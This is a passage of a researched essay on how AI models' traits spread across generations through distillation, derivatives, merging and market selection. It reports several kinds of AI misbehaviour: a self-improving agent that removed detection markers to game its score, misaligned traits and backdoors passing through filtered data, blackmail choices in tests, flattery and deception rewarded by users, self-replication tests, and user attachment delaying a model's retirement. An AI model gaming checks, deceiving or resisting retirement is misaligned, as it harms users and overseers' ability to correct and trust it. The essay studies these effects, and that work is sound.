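| 90 samples from the last model and 10 new ones from the original source | 96% | 95% | 0.22 |

Accumulation works because each new batch is a smaller part of the total, so its errors matter less. However, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* notes that a large excess of synthetic data still produces a worse model than real data alone. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes other work in which regularly adding new real data prevented collapse. Replacing the old text more slowly isn't enough, because in the model in *Drift and selection*, the share of text replaced in each round affects how fast variety disappears but not where the process ends.

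Total collapse is therefore unlikely for developers who keep their archives. An archive protects values less completely, because it preserves the range of views people had when they wrote it but not the views people form later.

### Iterated learning

Even without sampling error, a chain of learners can drift toward what its members were already inclined to believe. Researchers call this process iterated learning and first used it to study how languages evolve. In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved that a chain of Bayesian learners converges on the learners' prior, which is what they believed before seeing any data.

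For example, suppose every model starts out 80% confident that people like to hear bad news gently and 20% confident that they like it straight. It sees one example from its predecessor, which matches the predecessor's view 90% of the time. It then adopts each view with a probability equal to its updated confidence in that view. If the first model holds that people like bad news straight, the next has a 37% chance of holding that they like it gently. That chance rises to 77% after five generations and settles at 80%, as it would if the first model had held the gentle view. If examples match the predecessor's view 99% of the time, the chance takes about 50 generations to reach 77%, but it still settles at 80%.

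In this example, no view spreads because it is fitter. *Neutral evolution* (2011) describes a mathematical link between such chains and evolution without selection.

Real neural networks are not ideal Bayesian learners, so the theorem is only a guide. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tested the idea by having language models pass a text along a chain, with each model rewriting the previous version. The experimenters tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were. Small biases that hardly showed in one step could add up and draw the texts toward particular states, called attractors. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length, and it depended on the instructions and the model. Only the texts changed, not the models' values, because nobody retrained the models. Training a model on such texts could change its values.

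Gender bias seems to behave similarly in at least one case. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) tracked bias in a small Google model's synthetic data over three generations, and the bias appeared to approach the same level wherever it started. If so, bias would grow in data that started below that level and shrink in data that started above it, but three generations are too few to be sure.

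Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two open models on the models' own output for ten generations and measured how consistently the form of sentences matched their meaning. Without filtering, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The score held up when they kept the 70% of passages that another model rated most useful to a reader, but not when they kept a random 70%. All five of their predictions were correct, with large effects, but results this neat should be replicated before anyone relies on them.

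### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a "teacher", OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then trained a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.

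According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a student model trained on a teacher model's output named the teacher's favorite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite. The preference also passed to students trained on computer code from the teacher. A misaligned teacher produced misaligned students, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that one student, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed eliminating humanity.

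The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student started as the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why, and a simple version fits in a few lines. Suppose that both start with the same parameters and that the teacher's then change by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on some set of prompts, such as lists of numbers, respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. A small training step that reduces the square of this gap moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

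Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. Whatever the prompts are about, the student moves partly in the direction the teacher moved, if it moves at all, and that direction includes the love of owls. The argument covers one small step and doesn't say how large the effect is. It also fails if the student starts from different parameters, because Δ then has no particular meaning for it.

Researchers looked for the mechanism in several follow-up studies in 2026. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that an instruction such as "you love owls" acts much like a fixed push on the model's internal activity, and that the student learns to reproduce the push. They could predict which traits would transfer by adding such a push directly and checking whether the trait appeared. Adding a push didn't produce a preference for raccoons, rabbits,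 giraffes or frogs, and those preferences didn't transfer.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubted that the effect was robust. They found that it disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a method that takes less compute and trains a small added adapter while leaving the original parameters unchanged. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the same prompt as in training, but in only 13% with no prompt, compared with 9% before training.

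Feng, Springer and colleagues corrected part of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026). They chose the best learning rate separately for each adapter size and found that smaller adapters led to more transmission. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with the smallest adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning could also transmit the preference, but it needed far more data. Penalties that keep a student close to its starting point made transmission stronger. Developers who train on very large synthetic datasets therefore can't assume that full fine-tuning prevents transmission.

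A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs doesn't always acquire exactly the teacher's traits. In experiments with 30 favorite colors, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a related preference sometimes increased more in the student than the teacher's own preference did. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reported transmitting more complex traits, including a backdoor (hidden behavior that a trigger sets off) and a tendency to hack in an agent's environment, but also reported that success depends on the precise setup.

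### Habits that survive filtering

The Gemini study is closer to what developers do. Google DeepMind's researchers studied habits including doubting that the year was 2026 and choosing blackmail in a highly contrived test. They trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training set, with answers from different teacher models. Both habits persisted when the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when other companies' models did.

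The researchers then tried to find the answers responsible. About 7% of the prompts involved a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's eliminated the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts changed almost nothing. Likewise, replacing the answers to role-playing prompts, about 5% of the set, eliminated the blackmail, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. Apparently the student had to be trained on good answers to such prompts, and without them it generalized from the rest of the data.

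Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can use. A student model chose blackmail about 5% of the time before learning from a teacher that nearly always chose it, and 26% of the time afterward. Deleting the role-playing prompts left the rate at 26%, while replacing the answers to them cut it to 9%. In another test, a model denied about 1% of documented facts embarrassing to the Chinese government. After learning from a censored Chinese model, it denied about 35%, even though a filter had removed every answer identified as China-related (only four in 20,000). Adding 660 honest answers to questions about China cut the rate to about 5%.

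These teachers and students started from different parameters, so this probably isn't subliminal learning in the strict sense. A filter can miss faint traces of a trait in ordinary prose, though Feng and colleagues say that readers can often find them if they look. Blackmail also failed to transfer at all to one of Conmy's other students. Developers still face much the same problem, because a model may learn a habit even after they remove the visible examples of it.

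### Ten generations of owls

Most of this evidence covers a single step from teacher to student, though a few experiments in 2026 followed traits over more steps. The most important warning for the long run is that misalignment could pass from each version of a model to the next.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained three copies of a Qwen model to love owls and started a lineage from each. Every later generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers its predecessor generated. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% to 56% in the first step, then slowly to 21% by the tenth generation. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The researchers picked the teachers for two of the three lineages because much of their output passed a filter, so a typical lineage might lose the trait faster.

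Roe and colleagues tested seven traits, including flattery, misanthropy and superstitious optimism. When they trained a fresh copy of the original model each round on text from the previous round's model, traits mostly persisted or faded. Traits grew in only 12 of the 270 trials that used training documents. Growth was also fragile. In one case with chat answers, superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples but died out when it learned from 26. Models whose traits grew tended to become incoherent, and one eventually wrote little except lucky emojis.

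When each round instead continued from the previous model and always treated the newest model's answers as the better ones, traits grew reliably, with less loss of coherence. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained a model to answer as it would have if the prompt had also contained a harmless remark, such as "Excellent". The model went from complying with 31% of harmful requests to 97%, although its answers had been safe at the start and its mathematics scores held up. When the remark was "Do not help with my request", compliance did not increase.

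| Experiment | Where each round starts | What happened to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, owls | Original model | Fell from 100% to 21% in ten generations |
| Roe and colleagues, documents | Original model | Grew in 12 of 270 trials |
| Roe and colleagues, preferences | Previous model | Grew reliably |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, harmful compliance | Previous model | Rose from 31% to 97% |

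In these experiments, drift compounded mainly when the parameters carried over from round to round. Training a new model from scratch for each major release resembles the first two rows, while continually updating a deployed model on new user preferences is closer to the last two. All of the experiments used small models in artificial conditions, and the rounds in the last two rows are better described as updates to one model than as generations.

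A trait that fades a little each time can still be a problem if something keeps renewing it. Let z be the strength of an unwanted trait, ρ the fraction that each generation passes on, and b the amount that each new round of training adds. Then

z′ = ρz + b,

and if ρ is below 1, the trait settles at b/(1 − ρ). In the later generations of Vo's lineages, ρ was about 0.93. If people's ratings added one point of flattery per generation, flattery would then level off at about 14 points. With ρ at 0.5 it would level off at two. It would grow without limit only if ρ were 1 or more.

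Released models offer only indirect evidence. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared several generations of Qwen models with people in behavioral experiments. Pretrained models became more like people with each generation, but the gap that post-training opened up also widened. This is a directional change across real generations, but it concerns behavior in experiments more than values, and learning from earlier models may not have caused it.

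### Fixed points of reference

Fresh human data limits drift because it gives every generation something to learn from that the last model didn't write. The Gemini and censorship results suggest that a small amount can have a large effect if it covers the situations where the unwanted trait appears, though the good answers in those results came from other models. Choosing such data requires knowing which situations those are.

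Choosing the best synthetic data is a form of selection, so it can narrow values as well as protect them. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical study, shows that a model tends to collapse onto a narrow set of outputs when developers use one fixed reward to choose which data to keep. Under certain conditions, the model can settle on a lasting mixture instead if they use several rewards that reflect different preferences.

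Developers can also write down how a model should behave and train each version on that description. Google DeepMind's June 2026 post *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents to give it chosen traits and values. Related work suggests that what models read about AI affects how they behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found low rates of misalignment in models that had seen extra examples of well-behaved AI, regardless of the training stage in which they saw them.

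A written specification stays the same from one generation to the next, so a developer can compare each model with the text as well as with its predecessor. Its interpretation may still drift if earlier models write the training documents or grade the results. The specification also covers only the traits somebody thought to mention, which would probably not include a preference for owls.

Confirming that a trait has gone is also difficult. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, their tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but the models' internal activity was still shifted in the direction of the original owl-loving teachers. When the researchers added a tenth-generation model's internal shift to the original model, the original model mentioned owls in about 19% of its answers, even without the prompt.

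## Open-weight models, their derivatives and merges as evolving populations

The researchers who followed traits from one model to the next controlled every step. But when a developer releases an open-weight model, other people make the next generation from it, and most of them share the results on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models on 28 October 2026, about half a million more than the 2,669,509 that *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted on 28 February.

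### How a released model acquires descendants

Users make descendants in four main ways:

| Method | What the descendant inherits | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The parent's parameters as a starting point | Further training shifts them |
| Adapter | All of the parent's parameters, unaltered | Training adds a small extra set |
| Compression | Nearly the same parameters | The file stores them less precisely, so the model runs on cheaper hardware |
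| Merging | Parameters from two or more parents | The maker chooses how to combine them |

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced these relationships across 1.86 million models. In their data, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 children, 13 were compressed versions and five were fine-tuned. Only two children, both fine-tuned, had children of their own.

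Downloads and reuse are the obvious measures of a model's fitness, but they can rank models differently. The most downloaded model in the 2025 data was a small model that detects explicit images, while the one with the most direct derivatives was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Success is very unequal by either measure. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* that 1.5% of Hugging Face's model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads in the first seven months of 2026, and that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) found that only 2.24% of models had a link to a public application on Hugging Face, and that a tenth of those models held about 80% of the links.

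Ancestry is concentrated too. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer 2026 count of 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family and 82,506 derived from Google's models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告* (2026) that the Qwen figure had passed 170,000 by 1 December. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. Different counting rules may explain part of the gap. *The ATOM Report* (2026), for instance, counts a derivative only if it lists its parent model and has more than five downloads, and it excludes files merely converted to run on a home computer.

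Because Qwen models have so many descendants, a flaw in one release can reach thousands of products whose makers never checked for it. Shared ancestry may also make subliminal learning more likely, since it occurred mainly between models with the same starting parameters.

### What the family trees show

Laufer and colleagues wanted to know whether related models resemble one another. They compared the short structured text that accompanies each model on Hugging Face, which lists its license, languages, task and other labels. They counted the terms in each text, gave rare terms more weight, and treated the results as two lists of numbers, u and v. The similarity is then

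(u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when the texts share no terms.

Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs, as inheritance predicts. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to that parent. If fine-tuned models were copies of their parent with occasional random errors, they would be more similar to the parent than to each other. The researchers conclude that mutations are frequent and tend to go in the same direction.

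Sibling models could resemble each other more than their parent because they change in the same ways, but such changes would have to be very frequent. Suppose each child changes a trait with probability m, always to the same new value. A child then matches its parent with probability 1 − m. Two siblings match if both keep the old value or both change it, which has probability (1 − m)² + m². This is larger than 1 − m only if m is above one half. In the data, the license changed in 15% of cases and the task in 23%, so unless changes cluster in certain families, most of the extra similarity between siblings must come from other labels. Some of it may be an artifact, because siblings can both carry a label naming their parent, which the parent itself lacks.

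The direction of change is clearer for single traits. Licenses tended to change from restrictive company terms to permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent model's license. The 20 most common licenses can be ranked so that 84% of the changes among them go in the same direction. Models that listed many languages had descendants that listed few, usually including English. The parent's documentation was about twice as long as the child's, and about 30% of derivatives had documentation labeled as automatically generated.

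Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to pressures from the market and developers' habits. However, their measurements belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. They didn't test whether models with permissive licenses or thin documentation have more descendants, so the trends could occur without any selection. They also compared labels, not parameters or behavior, so the study can't show whether related models are similar in honesty or caution.

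Model lineages are also unusual by animal standards in their speed and parentage. Some had reached nearly 40 generations within a few years. A model can also have several parents that are distantly related to each other, although merges were much rarer than other kinds of descendant in the 2025 data.

### Merging two models

The simplest merge is an average. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of two models with the same architecture, the new model is

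θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂,

where λ is the first parent's share. Imagine a base model with just two parameters, (0.5, 0.5). One user trains it on Japanese and gets (0.9, 0.5), and another trains it on mathematics and gets (0.5, 0.8). With λ at one half, the merged model is (0.7, 0.65). It has half of what each parent learned.

Someone merging models can avoid this dilution by subtracting the base model from each parent and adding both differences to the base. Here the differences are (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.3), so the result is (0.9, 0.8), which contains everything both parents learned. Real models have billions of parameters, and the parents' changes often conflict. If training on mathematics had also lowered the first parameter to 0.3, its merged value would be 0.7, and the model would lose half of its change toward Japanese. Practical methods therefore discard small changes and resolve conflicts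 before adding. They generally need parents descended from the same base model, because otherwise the same position in the two files may serve unrelated functions.

People used to choose the proportions largely by intuition. Researchers at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, automated the choice in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024). They started with a Japanese model and two English mathematics models, all descended from the same base model. In the simplest version, a recipe consisted of six numbers, which set how strongly to weight each parent's changes to the base model and how many of those changes to keep. A recipe's score was the share of 1,069 Japanese-language mathematics problems that the merged model solved with its reasoning in Japanese. An evolutionary algorithm tried small batches of recipes and drew each new batch from the region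 where earlier recipes had scored well. After 1,000 trials, the researchers kept the best recipe.

The winning model solved 52% of a separate set of 250 problems, compared with 30% for the best parent and 35% for a merge by the same method with standard settings. Only the recipes evolve in this process, because the merged models are tested but not used as parents for new ones. The search doesn't have to be evolutionary. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a statistical search method that finds recipes of similar quality with far fewer trials.

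The score covered only mathematics and the language of the answer, so any other trait of the parents could rise or fall unnoticed. The winner averaged higher on a broad set of Japanese tests but did worse than its Japanese parent on one test of drawing inferences.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the variants are programs that rewrite themselves. The name refers to a theoretical machine that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

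Each agent's language model stays fixed, and only the code that gives it tools and a workflow varies. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, favoring agents that score well and have few children. The parent analyzes the record of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy then attempts real programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise, the system discards it.

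The run began with one agent. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Keeping weak agents helped, since the best agent's line of descent included two dips in performance. The gains were smaller when the agents always built on the latest version or when the original agent made all the changes. The new code also raised a different language model's score from 19% to 59.5%.

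Boudry counts this as breeding, while Müller and colleagues see it as a step toward the ecosystem scenario. Zhang and colleagues did choose the benchmarks, and the agents couldn't change the rules for choosing parents. Later systems loosen these limits a little. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two in which the agent can also rewrite the procedure for modifying itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses which agents to develop by measuring the productivity of a whole lineage. But a breeder can also judge a bull by its calves, so selecting by lineage doesn't by itself take control away from people.

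Selecting agents only by their test scores can produce agents nobody would want. Zhang and colleagues found no malicious behavior in the coding agents produced by their Darwin Gödel Machine, but they warn that its self-improvement loop could amplify misalignment over generations if benchmarks leave out safety. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, reported a small example from a side experiment in which agents earned points for not falsely claiming to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect such claims.

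### What happens to safety training

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they release it, but models derived from it can lose this training without anyone intending it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model further on ordinary, harmless instructions. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from under 1% to about 16%. Merging can have a similar effect. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found that common merging methods can pass one unsafe parent's behavior to the merged model, but that the merged model is much safer if the search for a merging recipe selects for safety as well as skill.

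Other users remove the safeguards on purpose. Sokhansanj, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), found more than 8,000 repositories with models altered this way. In his tests, unaltered models complied with about a fifth of unsafe requests, and altered ones with about four fifths.

The number of people who prefer such versions is harder to estimate. Of the 30 models trending on Hugging Face on 28 October 2026, four had names indicating that their safeguards had been removed. One, a version of Qwen3.8-27B, had 1.73 million downloads, compared with 7.52 million for the original. Two others, both versions of a DeepSeek model, had about 36,000 downloads between them. The original DeepSeek model and one ordinary compressed version had about 1.5 million, roughly 40 times as many.

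So there is real demand for models without safeguards, but on these figures most downloaders choose the ordinary version. The figures don't isolate the demand for missing safeguards, because the altered Qwen model was also in a format suited to home computers and was labeled as better at coding. The missing safeguards may have spread partly by hitchhiking on these features, which more people wanted. A list of trending models also shows what is getting attention in a given week, which may not be typical. People who want a model that refuses nothing also have more reason to download one, because companies that sell access to closed models rarely offer it.

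### Copying without help

All of these descendants exist because a person, or a program working for one, made them. The results of tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves unaided depend on how much of the job the test includes. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems, and 11 started a working copy of themselves. But the experimenters had already given the systems a computer that held the model's files.

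*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, also covers the other work that replication requires, such as paying for computing power and keeping a copy running long-term. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the groups. Models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last, and the researchers concluded that models didn't yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. By the end of 2025, the institute reported that the best models' success rate on simplified tasks of this kind had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%, though it still thought success in the real world unlikely. The experiment in self-copying through security flaws that Müller and colleagues cited in July 2026 came after that report.

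These tests show that the ability is growing quickly, but not that any population of AIs is sustaining itself outside a laboratory. Open-weight models have an advantage because they don't need to steal their own parameters from a guarded server.

### Who controls reproduction

Open-weight models are already undergoing natural selection in Lewontin's sense, because they meet all three of his conditions. They vary, descendants inherit most of their parents' parameters, and some models leave thousands of descendants while most leave none.

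The effects of selection among open-weight models haven't had much chance to accumulate. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of downloads went to models two or more steps removed from an original. Some lineages are much deeper, but most people use an original model or something close to it. Alibaba can also train a new Qwen from scratch instead of building on a popular derivative. A trait that spread among the derivatives would then reach the new model only if Alibaba copied it deliberately or the model picked it up from training data.

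A few developers control where most lineages begin. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that fine-tuned models became more concentrated in 2025 among descendants of five families: Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google's and DeepSeek's. After release, control passes to thousands of users who don't coordinate. This fits Boudry's picture of many breeders, except that a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

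Software is also starting to do some of the breeders' work. 凤凰网 reports that in September 2026, programs that identified themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, including datasets and applications as well as models. Most of these agents were presumably following someone's instructions, but it is unclear from the count how many owners looked at what their agents had published.

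## How markets and users select AI behavior

Most people use AI through a few companies' products. When they rate an answer, renew a subscription or come back the next day, they influence which behavior those companies keep. These quick choices can differ from what people would choose if they had time to think and knew the consequences. Hendrycks expects AIs that merely seem useful to spread because of this difference, while the critics who call AI domesticated expect customers to favor systems that serve them well.

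| Decision | What it rewards | How it can depart from considered interests |
|---|---|---|
| Rating an answer, when developers train on the ratings | Answers that please on first reading | Flattery pleases, and readers miss some errors |
| Voting on a public leaderboard | Answers that win a quick comparison | Tone and layout can outweigh accuracy |
| Buying or renewing | What the buyer expects for the price | Buyers may not see the defects or pay for the harm |
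| Spending time with a chatbot | Usefulness, but also habit and attachment | Heavy use can be bad for the user |
| Retiring a model | Models that many people use or would miss | A harmful model may have loyal users |

Leaderboards such as LMArena show visitors two anonymous answers and turn their votes into chess-style ratings. On the usual chess scale, a model that wins 56% of its comparisons with another model is rated about 42 points higher, so a slight preference for a friendly tone can move a model up the list. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena that it had tuned for conversation and that differed from the version it released.

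Purchases can also depend on first impressions. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced its GPT-4o model, before anyone could know what months of use would be like. A company that buys AI for bookkeeping can judge it better, because it can test the system on its own records and cancel if the totals are wrong.

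Time spent is probably the least reliable guide to what is good for users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that by April 2025 the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI says people return because ChatGPT is useful. But in a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use does harm, because unhappy people may use chatbots more.

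### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions, narrowed them down with ability and safety tests, and tried the best few on a small share of users. One version, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter people and prolong conversations. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), and it released the version on April 25 because the user data looked good.

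HH praised almost anything. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. More seriously, it encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Users complained at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A modest change in the weights of two signals can change which answer training favors. For example, if a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a frank one on the main signal but 3 points higher on user ratings, training favors the flattering answer once ratings make up more than 40% of the total weight.

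The withdrawal solved only part of the problem, because OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic. An older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding, so some of the flattery remained because it came with skills people wanted. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died, though a list of cases can't show how often the chatbot was the cause.

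### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzes 1,482 posts by 381 accounts over nine days that August. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and in about 13% the writers said their work depended on it. Posts that described the change as forced on users were more likely to mention rights, so OpenAI may have made the protest worse by removing the model without warning.

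In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Campaigners replied that ChatGPT kept switching people to newer models and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, more than 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters, and a petition had 23,930 signatures by October 11. By then, some campaigners were asking OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, or at least to promise not to delete them.

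OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on schedule. It kept some versions available to developers, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end on January 14, 2027.

### Did attachment protect the model?

Users' attachment probably made GPT-4o harder to retire. Their protest kept it in ChatGPT for 190 more days. The retirement notice also covered GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, but only GPT-4o received a special explanation. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The same could happen with any model trained to be a good companion.

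The delay was short, though, and work habits and anger about losing a choice also contributed to it. Once most people had moved to newer models, even determined fans couldn't change OpenAI's decision.

Some of GPT-4o's traits may last longer than the model. In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) says that feedback from people who wanted GPT-4o back "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some fans also built their own versions before the shutdown. Developers can imitate a retired model's popular traits, so retiring a model doesn't necessarily stop its traits from spreading. They could in principle keep GPT-4o's warmth and leave out its flattery, but only if they measure the two separately.

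### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

Several changes happened at once in the GPT-4o case. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tests more cleanly whether training for competitive success makes models less honest. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each wrote two messages per item, and another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 characters who chose between them. The researchers then trained each writer on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the training, the writer also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The writers had instructions to stay truthful.

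The table shows results for the second version. The last two columns give the share of messages that misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task | Model | Wins against its original version | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
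| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception usually rose, but from a low level. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing reported in the study's abstract is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in a thousand. The 6.3% gain in sales reported alongside it came from the other version of the training, in which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled, though it fell in Llama's. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won hardly any more customers, so some of the deception may be a side effect of the training rather than a cause of success.

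The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age and income instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in campaigns still increased on average, but election disinformation did not increase, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

All of these audiences were simulated. The researchers checked the gains with real people only for Llama's sales pitches, and people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. But nobody in that test had to use the product. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material. Customers who bought such a case might return it or leave a bad review, which would penalize the made-up detail.

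### Personas that users copied

In 2025, some users began spreading chatbot behavior by copying text. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) searched hundreds of Reddit accounts by hand and described "personas", characters that a chatbot takes on in conversation. These personas claimed to have awakened, often talked about spirals and consciousness, and encouraged their users to awaken others. Users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. They also made "spores", records detailed enough for a particular persona to continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked. Some users also published long manifestos meant to end up in the training data of future models.

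If the account is right, the evolving population here consists of texts, and one model can host many of them. Some texts probably spread more than others, as natural selection requires, but Lopez didn't count the copies.

Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a surge in early April and a decline after OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August. The timing suggests the late-March update played a part. Still, one person's reading of public posts can't show how common the personas were or how much of each story was true. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* says about 30% of cases led to a "project" such as spreading more prompts, but that figure has the same limitation because it is based on cases that people noticed online.

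One reader objected to the word "parasitic", arguing that people who believe a persona is a sentient being in trouble have an ordinary reason to help it, just as Christians spread the Bible because they believe it. Lopez replied that good motives in the host don't stop something from being a parasite, and that the personas had encouraged their users' sense of self-importance. The reader is right that predicting which texts will spread requires knowing why people share them.

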